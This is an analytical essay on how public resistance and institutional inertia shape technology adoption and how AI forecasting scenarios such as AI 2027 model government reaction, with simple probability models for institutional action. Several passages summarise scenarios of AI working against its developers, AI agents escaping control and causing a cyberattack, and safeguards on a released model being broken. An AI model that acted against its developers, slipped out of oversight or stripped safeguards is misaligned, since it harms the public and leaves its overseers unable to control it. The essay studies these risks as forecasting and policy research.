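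There is good evidence that waiting makes a technology more expensive or disruptive to give up. Countries that had not yet built reactors dropped their plans at little expense, while American utilities lost large sums on some reactors they abandoned during construction. The European Union halted GM approvals while its farmers were growing almost none of these crops. By 2010 GM seed covered 93% of American soybean land, and a similar halt there would have disrupted most of the crop.

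Collingridge's dilemma fits the timing of reactions less well. The scientists at Asilomar adopted safeguards before anyone had shown any harm, and relaxed them as evidence accumulated. Many of the bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing came before anyone had credibly done either. In each case, people could picture the danger long before it was real. Late control is not always weak either. Australia's age limit, for example, closed or restricted millions of accounts. The dilemma is a better guide to how difficult a reaction will be than to when it will come.

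### Three readings of resistance

A forecaster also needs a view of why people resist a technology, because the reasons affect what happens next. Mokyr argues that resistance is usually rational, because almost every new technique makes some people worse off. Skilled workers lose the value of what they spent years learning, and older ones have less time to learn something else. The people who gain could compensate those who lose, but they rarely do, partly because it is hard to identify the losers and measure their losses. Losses also tend to fall on a few people while gains are spread over many, so the losers find it easier to organise.

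Losers have little power in a market. They can refuse to buy a product, but they can't stop anyone else from buying it. They therefore try to change who decides. Mokyr writes the rule by which a society chooses a technology as

G = αG<sub>M</sub> + βG<sub>D</sub> + (1 − α − β)G<sub>V</sub>

Here G<sub>M</sub> is the market's decision, G<sub>D</sub> is the decision of an authorised body such as a parliament, a court or a panel of experts, and G<sub>V</sub> is the result of a popular vote. The weights α and β are the shares of decisions that go to the market and to authorised bodies. People fight first over the weights and then over the result within whichever arena they chose. The Calvert Cliffs ruling strengthened the courts' role in licensing reactors. Ohio's charter amendments moved decisions about data centres from officials to voters.

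Whether a technology is adopted can depend on who makes the decision. By 1992 about 62% of Americans on public water supplies received fluoride, which protects teeth. The share was generally lower in western states, where voters often decided the matter by referendum. It was 16% in California and 2% in Nevada. A forecaster who understood fluoride but not how communities decided whether to add it would have missed most of that difference.

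Vested interests explain the dockers' strikes and the objections to data centres well, but not the GM dispute, because the supermarkets had no competing product to protect and European seed companies lost business. Mokyr sets out to show that resistance need not be irrational, yet describes the fear of modified crops as irrational and costly.

Bauer argues that resistance can improve technology, and compares it to acute pain, which draws attention to a problem and makes a person change what they are doing. Protest can likewise reveal faults that designers missed and force them to adapt. Bauer's example is an eight-year software project at a Swiss bank, where staff resistance revealed a mismatch between users' and designers' expectations.

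Nuclear power offers mixed evidence for this argument. Reactors that waited longer for an American licence had fewer minor safety incidents, and German protesters kept utilities from building plants they did not need. But Bauer also presents the shrinking forecasts of world nuclear power as an effect of resistance. The forecast for 2000 fell by more than three quarters between 1977 and 1990, and much of that fall reflected slower growth in demand. Bauer concedes that separating resistance from other causes requires detailed study of each case. The analogy with pain could also be used to excuse any protest as useful, even where the technology did not clearly improve, as when a court revoked the permits for Golden Rice.

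The third reading, which Bauer's *Technophobia* (1995) criticises, treats resistance as misplaced fear. Nineteenth-century doctors, for example, diagnosed a railway phobia, with symptoms such as frenzy at the sight of a passing locomotive. Later writers described opposition to nuclear power as a phobia that the media had spread. Bauer objects that the word "phobia" is not neutral, because it classifies an objection as an illness and so excuses others from answering it.

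Mokyr shows how reasonable people could disagree about nuclear power without either side having a phobia. Suppose one group thinks a reactor has a 0.1% chance of a major disaster each year and another thinks 0.001%. If a country runs 100 reactors for 30 years, or 3,000 reactor-years, the first group should expect three disasters and the second 0.03, so they can want opposite policies even if they agree about everything else.

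Fear of a technology can still be out of proportion to its risks. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a study of nuclear power by the research group AI Impacts, cites an estimate of the effects of Germany closing half its reactors after Fukushima. By that estimate, replacing their output caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and added $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage, while avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents saved about $0.2 billion a year.

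Resistance caused by losses should weaken when someone compensates the losers, resistance caused by faults in the technology should weaken when designers fix them, and resistance caused by unfamiliarity should fade with time. IVF became familiar and also gave patients what they wanted, so it fits more than one of these explanations. Opposition to GM food in Europe outlasted two decades of safe use elsewhere, which counts against unfamiliarity as the main cause. The gene-editing law of 2026 came only after scientists had changed the technique, but lawmakers kept the strict rules for the two original traits.

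### Technologies that people left alone

The strongest evidence that forecasters might underestimate reactions comes from technologies that people had good reason to develop but didn't. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by AI Impacts, covers three cases in detail: nuclear power in some countries; geoengineering, which would cool the climate deliberately, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere; and "challenge trials", in which researchers test a vaccine by infecting volunteers. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. A forecaster who looked only at incentives would have expected too little restraint in all three cases.

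AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of the restraint to social norms, especially when regulation backs them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because they take the blame for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Restraint can also sustain itself. When companies build few reactors, they learn little about building them cheaply, so reactors stay expensive and companies keep building few.

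AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone gave up a valuable technology because of harms that would fall on others. It excludes technologies that spread despite objections, so a count of its cases can't show how often people give up such technologies. The project has yet to investigate a longer list of possible examples, including airships and fracking in some countries.

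It is also unclear how strong the temptations were. AI Impacts estimates that cheaper nuclear power would save the United States $16 billion a year, assuming that nuclear plants replace coal for a fifth of the country's electricity (800 million megawatt-hours) and save $20 per megawatt-hour. It expects almost no direct saving if they replace natural gas, which has already displaced much of American coal. The group's main reason for doubt is uncertainty about who would have profited. For example, society would have gained from earlier covid vaccines, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned more from them.

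Geoengineering is the clearest case of researchers holding back without a law, and it also shows how suddenly such restraint can weaken. Scientists had avoided the subject for decades until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold. Small campaign groups still stopped outdoor experiments by protesting, so the change among scientists did not carry over to the public. A forecaster in 2005 would have needed separate predictions for scientists and the public.

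## What AI scenarios assume about institutions

Politics is harder to leave out of a scenario, a detailed account of one way the future could go, than out of a growth curve. A scenario's writers have to decide what presidents, voters and rival companies do while the technology improves. Several groups have published scenarios for AI up to about 2030. They differ on who would react to AI and how much any reaction could affect the outcome.

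### A leak and a committee

The best-known AI scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research, and by the end of 2027 its AI is far better than any person at every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo and his co-writers said they aimed to predict accurately, and they chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, although their median dates were later.

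The public in this story dislikes AI from the start. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against it in Washington. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. This opposition has almost no effect on the company. Its rivals call for immediate regulation to slow it down, but the president is already on its side. The White House offers the public job training and unemployment insurance and concentrates on staying ahead of China.

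In the scenario *AI 2027*, a whistleblower gives *The New York Times* a memo in October 2027 warning that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The government then amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of managers and officials, which must decide whether to keep using the suspect AI.

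The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and a small group of people keeps control. The endings differ because two committee members change sides. The scenario attributes the vote to slow down partly to immense public pressure, but the same leak and outcry also come before the vote to carry on.

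The contract amendment is the most realistic part of the scenario's politics, because officials can amend a contract in weeks without waiting for Congress. The next step in the slowdown ending is harder to believe. A month after the leak, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

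In a note, the AI Futures Project explains that this is possible because the companies' leaders cooperate, accept token payments and file no lawsuits. It wrote in an earlier note that resistance from them would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". If each of the five had a 90% chance of going along and they decided independently, all five would do so only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). They would probably negotiate together, which would raise the odds, but one determined company could still take the government to court.

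Courts appear in the story mainly as something the characters want to avoid. State and local governments are missing. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world, and chips and electricity limit their construction, but zoning boards do not.

### British scenarios without British policy

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) contains five scenarios that the office wrote in 2023. The office started with five important but uncertain factors: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. Taking two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The office discarded the implausible ones, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative among the remaining 13. One of the five, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", includes a strong public backlash against automation.

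The office wrote all five scenarios as "policy off", meaning that the British government takes no new action on AI before 2030. It did this so that departments could test how a proposed law would perform in a future that doesn't already include it. The office also said it was "implausible" that the government would really do nothing.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a revision published in June 2026, keeps this rule. It has six factors because the office separated job losses from adoption. The office counts public trust as part of adoption, and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor.

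| Scenario | Public opinion in 2030 | Adoption score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Considerable opposition, with populist parties campaigning against AI | 1 |
| Open Frontier | Mixed | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | Fairly high trust | 4 |
| Transformation Economy | Large protests, with AI the decisive political issue | 5 |
| Take-Off | Mass protests | 4 |

The average adoption score is 3.3 in the three scenarios with organised opposition and 3.5 in the other two, so opposition makes little difference overall. It deters some organisations from using AI in Slow Burn, but in Transformation Economy, where AI is the issue that decides British politics, adoption is as high as the scale allows. According to an annex, this is because the office assumed in every scenario that neither regulation nor public backlash had stopped AI from spreading. The office acknowledges that public trust could be one of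 the most important influences on adoption, especially if it led the government to intervene, but it left such intervention out of the scenarios.

In these scenarios, foreign governments take action but the British government does not. In Take-Off, the United States controls access to the best systems and China nationalises its AI industry. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead allied countries to agree on safety standards.

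A scenario that leaves out government policy can still include the effects of a backlash. British supermarkets dropped GM ingredients because customers objected, not because of a new law. Banks, schools or hospitals could drop an AI system for the same reason. The office allows for this in its Slow Burn scenario, where AI is weakest, but hardly at all in the scenarios where AI does the most damage to people's jobs.

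### Three laws in seven months

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, summarises five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and whether one organisation or many control it. The think tank warns that many people underestimate how strongly societies may resist AI. It says it gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, so its scenarios are not entirely independent of that project's.

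One ending, "Decentralised mayhem", follows such resistance from start to finish. In late 2027 a company releases a powerful model that anyone can download, with safeguards against misuse. Campaigners ask for regulation. Governments refuse, because models they can run themselves help them provide public services and keep sensitive data safe. In December researchers break the safeguards, and criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, transport firms and local councils. People protest in major capitals. By mid-2028 the United States, the European Union and China have all passed matching laws against publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but the laws cannot remove the copies already online. The limit is about a tenth of what the largest models in the story used two years earlier.

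The first part of this sequence is familiar, since governments have often waited for a visible harm and then moved quickly. The speed at the end is unfamiliar, because three rival governments pass the same law within about seven months. Germany's parliament acted faster after Fukushima, but it was returning to an earlier policy and needed no other government to agree. The European Union alone took almost three years over gene-edited plants.

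American politics in 2026 offers little evidence for that pace. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal AI bill, GAAIA, that some supporters of regulation considered worth passing. House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and House Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

### Institutions as the brake

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products and adopting those products. Invention can be fast, but adoption is only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. American factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because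 owners had to redesign buildings and working routines around them. In medicine and other risky fields, safety rules slow adoption further.

This forecast therefore depends heavily on institutional inertia, the tendency of institutions to keep their existing rules and routines after conditions have changed. Recent figures support this assumption more for organisations than for individuals. According to the Government Office for Science, about one firm in four used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. But ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release and 800 million by October 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026.

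This essay and *AI 2027* disagree mainly about whether slow adoption matters for the most dangerous step. In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain uses its AI on its own research, so it doesn't need hospitals, schools or regulators to accept the AI, and existing law doesn't require anyone's permission. Institutional inertia slows a technology when existing rules require approval, but it leaves companies free where there are no rules. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that better methods still have to become products that organisations adopt before they transform the economy. That is a strong answer about economic growth, but a weaker one about the risk that an AI inside a company acts against its makers.

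Economists can predict slow growth from AI without considering politics. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work, measured by pay, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a total productivity gain of 0.66%.

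The calculation has no term for regulation. If a law kept AI out of a third of the affected tasks, an economist would have to lower one of the shares by hand, which would reduce the gain to 0.44%. The 23% comes from a study of what computer vision costs, so it does not cover licences, lawsuits or union contracts. Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2023 and earlier, and current systems can do far more. An economic forecast may therefore be cautious about the technology and still assume that institutions will do nothing.

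The table compares these works. The row for the Centre for Future Generations covers only "Decentralised mayhem".

| Work | Who acts | When | With what force | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The president and a ten-member committee | Within weeks of a leak in October 2027 | Can stop the leading AI | Lawsuits, states, local votes |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | An angry public | By 2030 | A backlash with no British policy response | British policy, deliberately |
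| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Protesters, populist parties, foreign governments | By 2030 | Opposition slows adoption in one scenario of five | British policy, deliberately |
| Centre for Future Generations | American, European and Chinese lawmakers | About seven months after a harm | A ban that comes too late to recall the models | Disputes that would delay the laws |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Employers and regulators | Over decades | Slow adoption throughout the economy | Dates for particular rules |
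| Acemoglu | Nobody | Never | None | All politics |

No row contains a local vote, which is how American voters restricted AI in November 2026.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

In February 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each prediction with a number, the graders calculated how fast the real figure had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the graders preferred to average by category. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion, while scores on a well-known coding test were behind.

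These predictions concern technology and companies. The protest, the approval ratings and the committee all come later in the story, so the 65% does not measure how well the writers understood the public or the government.

The slower pace still affects the scenario's politics because election dates are fixed. At 65% of the predicted speed, counted from the start of 2025, the events of October 2027, including the leak, would happen around March 2029. In the slowdown ending, the vice president campaigns in March 2028 on the administration's record of preventing a dangerous superintelligence. On the slower timetable, the leak would come a year after that campaign, and the new president who takes office in January 2029 would decide how to respond.

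*AI 2027* first forecasts a public reaction in late 2026, when 10,000 people protest in Washington over job losses. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes much smaller demonstrations around the time of a dispute over military AI early that year. Organisers counted up to 500 people at a march past the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and 200 marched on Virginia's state capital against data centres. Protests would have had to grow twentyfold within the year to reach the predicted size. The scenario correctly predicted public hostility, but much of that hostility went into local votes on data centres.

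The forecast is for 20% in Gallup's poll in October 2027, and a year before that date the share was 1%. Even on the slower timetable, it would have to grow twentyfold in less than two and a half years. In the story, however, a leak causes most of the rise, which would not show up beforehand in a steady trend.

### When the government did intervene

In 2025, the forecasting company FutureSearch worked with the AI Futures Project on the scenario's dates. Its five forecasters adapted the project's models to predict when an AI would be able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. Their median forecast was 2032. They expected slower progress than the scenario's writers did because of bottlenecks in research, commercial incentives and government intervention.

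A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the date to 2031. The reviewer saw "an unnerving number of parallels" between the story and events, many of them involving the American government. In the story, the Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain but is slowed by its own bureaucracy, one of the scenario's few examples of institutional inertia. In reality, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Federal judge Rita Lin blocked the designation.

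The reviewer also points out that the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which the government uses in the scenario. But the resemblance is loose. In the scenario, the president uses the law to gather computing power in one company, whereas the Pentagon wanted to force a company to remove safeguards. The scenario's officials dismiss individual employees who sympathise with AI safety, while the real officials tried to exclude a whole company. The real company sued, which nobody does in the scenario.

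These events also fit only part of FutureSearch's original forecast. Its forecasters were right to expect government intervention, but they expected it to slow AI down, and the Pentagon was pushing for fewer limits. Nobody can score a prediction of "government intervention" unless it specifies whether the intervention will speed AI up or slow it down. The reviewer still thinks government friction is real but doubts it will slow development much.

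The other forecasters also changed their dates for reasons that had little to do with politics. During 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his median later, to 2029, and his co-writer Eli Lifland pushed his to early 2032, partly because progress was slower than expected. In April 2026 both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, because the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete had been doubling every four months and new coding agents had impressed them.

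### Why write a story

Kokotajlo and his co-writers argue that writing a complete story makes them notice questions they would otherwise miss. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, wrote the story through to an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also value the dates and numbers in the story because these let other people check it later and see where it was wrong. The AI Futures Project uses the results alongside its statistical models to make forecasts.

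AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies the method to policy proposals, arguing that anyone who recommends a policy should be able to write a plausible story in which it makes things better. By doing this, the group found a gap in its own plan for a pause agreed between the United States and China. Neither country could check whether the other was complying, so the group added a crash programme to develop verification technology. It also questions laws that would make AI companies liable for harm. In a scenario where a Chinese rival is two months behind in October 2027, the fear of a lawsuit would probably not determine whether OpenBrain kept using its AI.

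The AI Futures Project's main test of a story is whether every actor in it is following its own interests. When a reader objected that President Trump often does not, the group replied that the test was only a sanity check, and that a plan is weaker if it works only when an important actor behaves against its incentives.

The test catches unrealistic motives better than unrealistic procedures. A writer in 1977 who asked only what each side wanted from a gene-splicing law would probably have written a story in which Congress passed one, and would have missed the dispute over local rules that held up the legislation.

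The group admits other weaknesses. A story has to follow one path and can't easily include statements like "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI." Writing out the details can make an author more confident but no better informed. It can also make readers overconfident, because people judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it.

The objection that matters most for institutions came from another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, who pointed out that every concrete story settles who is allowed to decide, who can overrule them and who will obey without being forced, usually without saying so. In *AI 2027* the president decides, nobody overrules him and five large companies obey. The scenario acknowledges this in its notes, but in the main text the government takes over an industry in a sentence.

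A vaguer forecast would conceal more of its assumptions about institutions. FutureSearch's "government intervention" named no agency, law or date, whereas anyone will be able to check whether the oversight committee in *AI 2027* exists and how it came about. The more serious limitation of *AI 2027* is that its two endings vary so few of its political assumptions. They diverge at one committee vote, and the scenario follows the consequences for AI in great detail. Neither ending includes a court blocking the takeover of the five companies, or OpenBrain failing to get permission to build its next data centre.

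## How a scenario could model institutional inertia

Scenario writers could vary the behaviour of institutions much more than *AI 2027* does by estimating the chance that an institution takes binding action in a given year, such as passing a law, issuing a rule or ruling for a plaintiff. That chance should rise after a focusing event, since institutions have often done little for years and then moved quickly after a visible harm.

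### A yearly chance of action

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of binding action is 5% in an ordinary year and 30% in a year with a visible disaster. Suppose also that one year in five has a disaster and that years are independent. The overall yearly chance of action is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%. The chance of no action for five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of action within five years is about 41%. Within two years it is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

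A technology that takes five years to transform an industry would therefore have about a two in five chance of facing a binding rule in that time, compared with about one in five for a technology that takes two years. The same institutions would look far more inert beside the faster technology. For the faster one to have the same 41% chance, the yearly chance of a binding rule would have to be 23%, which in this model would require a disaster in nearly three years out of four.

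| Years with a disaster | Chance of action in a year | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| One in five | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| Two in five | 15% | 28% | 56% |
| Every year | 30% | 51% | 83% |

A faster technology may also cause more accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as organisations connect AI agents to complex systems. Doubling the disaster rate raises the five-year chance of action from 41% to 56%. But people may get used to frequent accidents, and Birkland defines a focusing event as fairly rare. If disasters became twice as common and the chance of action in a disaster year fell from 30% to 17.5%, the overall yearly chance of action would stay at 10%.

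Treating the years as independent is a simplification, because a writer may not know whether a country's true chance of acting each year is 5% or 15%. If both seem equally likely, the estimate starts at 10%. After five years without action, the 5% rate becomes more likely and the estimate falls to about 8.6%. Long inaction is some evidence that more inaction will follow, until conditions change.

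### Whether disasters produce laws

The example makes binding action six times as likely in a disaster year, and the research on disasters gives that assumption uneven support.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries using governments' scores of their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. Countries with more frequent or more severe floods, storms and other hazards in 2007–2011 did not improve more in the following four years. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, and it stayed that way when the researchers changed the baseline period or the measure of severity. However, self-assessment is a rough measure of policy, and a steady improvement in preparedness is different from a new law.

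Disasters can also raise concern without producing legislation. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) examines eight major storms that hit Western Europe in 1990. Finland, Denmark, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had the largest increase over their usual number of disasters. Over the next decade, those four passed fewer laws to limit climate change than the other 12 countries in the study. Yet public concern about global warming tended to rise more in countries where the storms did more economic damage. Galanis and colleagues suggest that rebuilding uses up the money, staff time and political attention that new laws need. They present the storms as an illustration, since 16 countries are too few to establish a cause.

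Neither study settles what would happen after an AI disaster. A government can close a reactor or order a company to withdraw an AI model, but it can't control storms, and its own climate laws do little to protect the country from the next one.

American gun laws are a closer comparison, because legislatures can restrict what caused the harm. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 firearm bills from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law, and compared states that had a mass shooting with states that had none. A shooting raised the number of gun bills by about 15% in the following year, but had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun control. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, a shooting roughly doubled the number of laws that loosened it. The data on direction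 are incomplete, because the people who classified the laws disagreed about almost half of them.

If a disaster only doubled the chance of action, from 5% to 10%, the five-year figure in the example would be 27% instead of 41%. A writer who assumes a much larger jump should therefore explain it and say which direction the new law would take.

### Estimating the chance

Scenario writers could estimate the yearly figure from past cases using survival analysis, which tracks the share of countries that have not yet acted at each date. *Governance in Crisis*, a study of the covid pandemic, used survival curves to compare how soon countries with better and worse governance scores introduced measures such as school closures.

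The method solves a problem with Mullins's measure of forecasting errors, that an event that never happens has no date. Suppose ten countries adopt a technology in the same year. One passes a law in the second year, two do so in the fourth, and seven have no law after five years. The average wait among the countries that acted is 3.3 years, which makes legislatures look quick. But if we count each country's years until it passed a law, or all five years if it didn't, the total is 45 country-years. Three laws in 45 country-years is a yearly chance of 6.7%, and at that rate the average wait would be 15 years.

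### What the pandemic showed about speed

The covid pandemic tested how fast governments can move when a danger is obvious. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, in *Follow my leader*, tracked five standard measures across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Four of the five, including school and workplace closures, reached about 80% of those countries within two weeks in March 2020. The number of neighbours that had already acted predicted when a country acted, but the number of deaths it was recording did not.

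Congress also acted quickly in 2020, enacting three laws worth about $2.3 trillion within a few weeks, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *The COVID-19 Recession Is Unfolding Faster than the Great Recession*. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress took about five years to enact $1.8 trillion of support, and its largest bill came a year after the first. The harm came faster in 2020 too, when 22 million Americans claimed unemployment benefits in four weeks, as many as in all of 2008. Reaction lags can therefore shrink when the damage is fast and visible to everyone. The example's 30% would have been far too low for March 2020.

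Countries copied each other's pandemic measures, so a scenario can't assume that they decide independently. The copying makes the three matching laws that the Centre for Future Generations imagined seem less far-fetched, though most of the pandemic measures were temporary orders that each government could issue alone.

A joint decision took much longer. The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) vote, adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the closures. The agreement left out the details of how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas, explains that countries can sign the agreement only after they have adopted an annex on that subject. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that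 in November 2026 they were aiming to adopt the annex in May 2027.

Some of the emergency powers soon provoked a backlash. By September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health authorities, according to KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*. In Indiana, after county commissioners gained the power to review health orders, people in one county stopped reporting violations to the public health officer. Older laws also limited the pandemic response. In 1989, during the AIDS crisis, Oregon barred employers from requiring health workers to take an HIV vaccine if one became available. No HIV vaccine has arrived, but in 2021 that law prevented the state from requiring covid vaccination for health workers.

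Researchers disagree about whether democracies responded more slowly to COVID-19. Sebhatu and colleagues found that stronger democracies took about 6% longer to act. But *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, includes a study of 152 countries in which democracy did not predict response speed. The pandemic alone does not justify a scenario in which authoritarian governments are faster in every crisis.

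### Separate clocks

The pandemic measures took weeks, the state laws that undid some of them took a year or more, and the treaty is still unfinished. A single yearly probability of an institutional response hides these differences. A better model would separately estimate the timing of changes in public opinion, local vetoes, court rulings, legislation and enforcement.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) has a working example of this for one kind of institution. It simulates a market for AI models with a regulator that can intervene each month if incidents pass a threshold. After using a measure, the regulator has to wait before using it again:

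| Measure | Wait in months |
|---|---|
| Emergency investigation | 0 |
| Request for voluntary commitments | 3 |
| Public advisory | 4 |
| Compulsory safety disclosure | 6 |
| Audit | 8 |
| Financial penalty | 10 |

When a language model plays the regulator instead, the simulation imposes only a three-month wait after each action. In both versions, the waits limit how often the regulator acts. In the historical cases, the long delay came before the first binding action, so a scenario would also need a wait before that action.

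Delays can also follow one another. Many laws take effect long after they pass, and enforcement starts later still. Suppose legislators have a 10% chance each year of passing a law that takes effect two years after it passes. For the law to be in force within five years, they have to pass it in the first three, which has a 27% chance. Without the delay, the chance would be 41%. The chance that the law is in force within two years is zero.

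Other institutional processes run in parallel, and their number depends on the target. Suppose that each year the chance of a binding restriction is 20% from a local vote, 10% from a state legislature, 5% from a court and 2% from Congress, all independent. Someone building a data centre faces all four, so the chance of at least one restriction is 33% in one year and 55% over two. A company training a model in an existing building faces no local vote, so its chances are 16% and 30%. A law about jobs would need a different list that includes unions and employers.

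A scenario also needs a probability that legislators will repeal a rule. If they have a 10% chance each year of passing a rule, and the same chance of repealing it once it exists, then after 20 years the chance that they have passed it at some point is 88%, but the chance that it is in force is only 49%. A scenario that ignored repeal would count Sweden's nuclear phase-out, which parliament later reversed, as a success for opponents of nuclear power.

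Institutions may also promote the technology. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) urges governments to promote AI and criticises moratoriums on data centres as blunt measures that drive investment elsewhere. The institute is an advocate, but the surveys it cites can help a writer set different probabilities for different countries. In Britain 45% of adults see AI mainly as a risk to society and 16% as an opportunity, while 76% of Indians and 79% of Nigerians say they trust AI. A writer could reasonably give India a higher chance of subsidies and Britain a higher chance of restrictions, though public opinion predicts laws poorly.

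### Political wargames

Researchers can get some idea of how often institutions act from historical cases, but those cases are little help with a crisis that has no precedent. For such a crisis, researchers use wargames, in which people play officials and decide what to do.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times with different players. In each session, 10 to 16 people played the senior officials who advise an American president on national security. They first learned of a massive cyberattack that nobody could trace. About a week later in game time, they heard that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. The players' preferred responses differed widely, and were often incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI.

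Whether a disaster prompts action against AI depends on whether officials can show that AI caused it, so the model could give the two cases separate probabilities. The 30% in the example could be an average of 50% for disasters that officials can trace to AI and 10% for those they can't, if the two kinds are equally common.

In another RAND game, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who thought the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. A belief that time is short could therefore lead the president to act faster. It could also bring in the courts, but nobody in the robot insurgency game played a judge, a governor or a member of Congress.

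Smith and colleagues think American policy on advanced AI will probably develop through crises instead of in advance. That fits a model with a low ordinary rate and a high disaster rate, but California, New York and Illinois passed their AI safety laws without a disaster. Four runs are also too few to estimate how often a government would choose each response. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) covers a longer-running game, Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, but draws its lessons from interviews with three senior facilitators. Such games are better for finding branches a writer had not thought of than for estimating their probabilities.

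*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to organise those branches. It criticises governments for ranking AI risks by likelihood and preparing for the worst of the likely ones, even though experts disagree enormously about the likelihoods. It proposes sampling scenarios systematically across a few stated factors, then rating how well each government capability would perform in each scenario. A scenario writer could make institutional behaviour one of the factors. For example, the writer could combine fast or slow technology, a disaster or none, and a government that restrains the technology, promotes it or does nothing. That gives 12 scenarios, and the writer could tell one in full and describe the other 11 in a paragraph each.

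### A checklist for scenario writers

If a scenario has the United States stop companies from training larger AI models after an accident, its writers could take five steps to make the politics easier to check.

1. State the assumption. "Congress gives the president power to stop training runs within six months" is an assumption that readers can dispute. "The government steps in" is too vague to dispute.
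2. Name the veto points. The companies could ask a court to suspend the order, a Senate committee could sit on the bill, and a state might refuse to cooperate. For each one, the writers should say why it does not stop the plan.
3. Add a branch for the opposite reaction. After a cyberattack, officials might loosen the rules so that defenders can have more powerful AI, much as some states loosened gun laws after shootings.
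4. Use conditional forecasts. An example is "If federal investigators find that an AI agent shut down ten or more hospitals for a day, there is a 30% chance that Congress passes a binding limit on training within 12 months." The writers can be right about Congress even if the accident never happens.
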